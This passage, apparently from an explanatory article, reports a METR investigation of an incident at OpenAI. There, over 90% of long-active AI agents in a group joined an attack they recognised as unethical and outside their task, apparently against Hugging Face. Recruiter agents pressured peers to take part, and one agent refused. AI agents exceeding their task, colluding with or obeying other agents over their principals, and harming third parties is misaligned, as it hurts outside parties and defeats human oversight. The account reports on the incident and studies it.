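The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the group's research would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Over 90% of the agents that had been active in the group for some hours before the attack soon took part.

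The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told some that they had nothing to lose because they were already disqualified. Recruiters could also apply considerable pressure, so some of the apparent generosity may have been compliance. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Tel Aviv University sociology researcher Or Rubin offers three hypotheses to explain the behaviour: training to be agreeable, the many examples of solidarity in human writing, and training that rewards a group for a shared result. The METR investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

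The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, so their counts are approximate. The incident also wasn't a test of game-playing, so it can't show whether practice at competitive games makes agents more or less willing to help one another. It does show that agents can be strongly inclined to help their partners while having little regard for anyone else. According to the version of the report on LessWrong, one agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. That made it less helpful to the other agents, but it treated Hugging Face better than they did.
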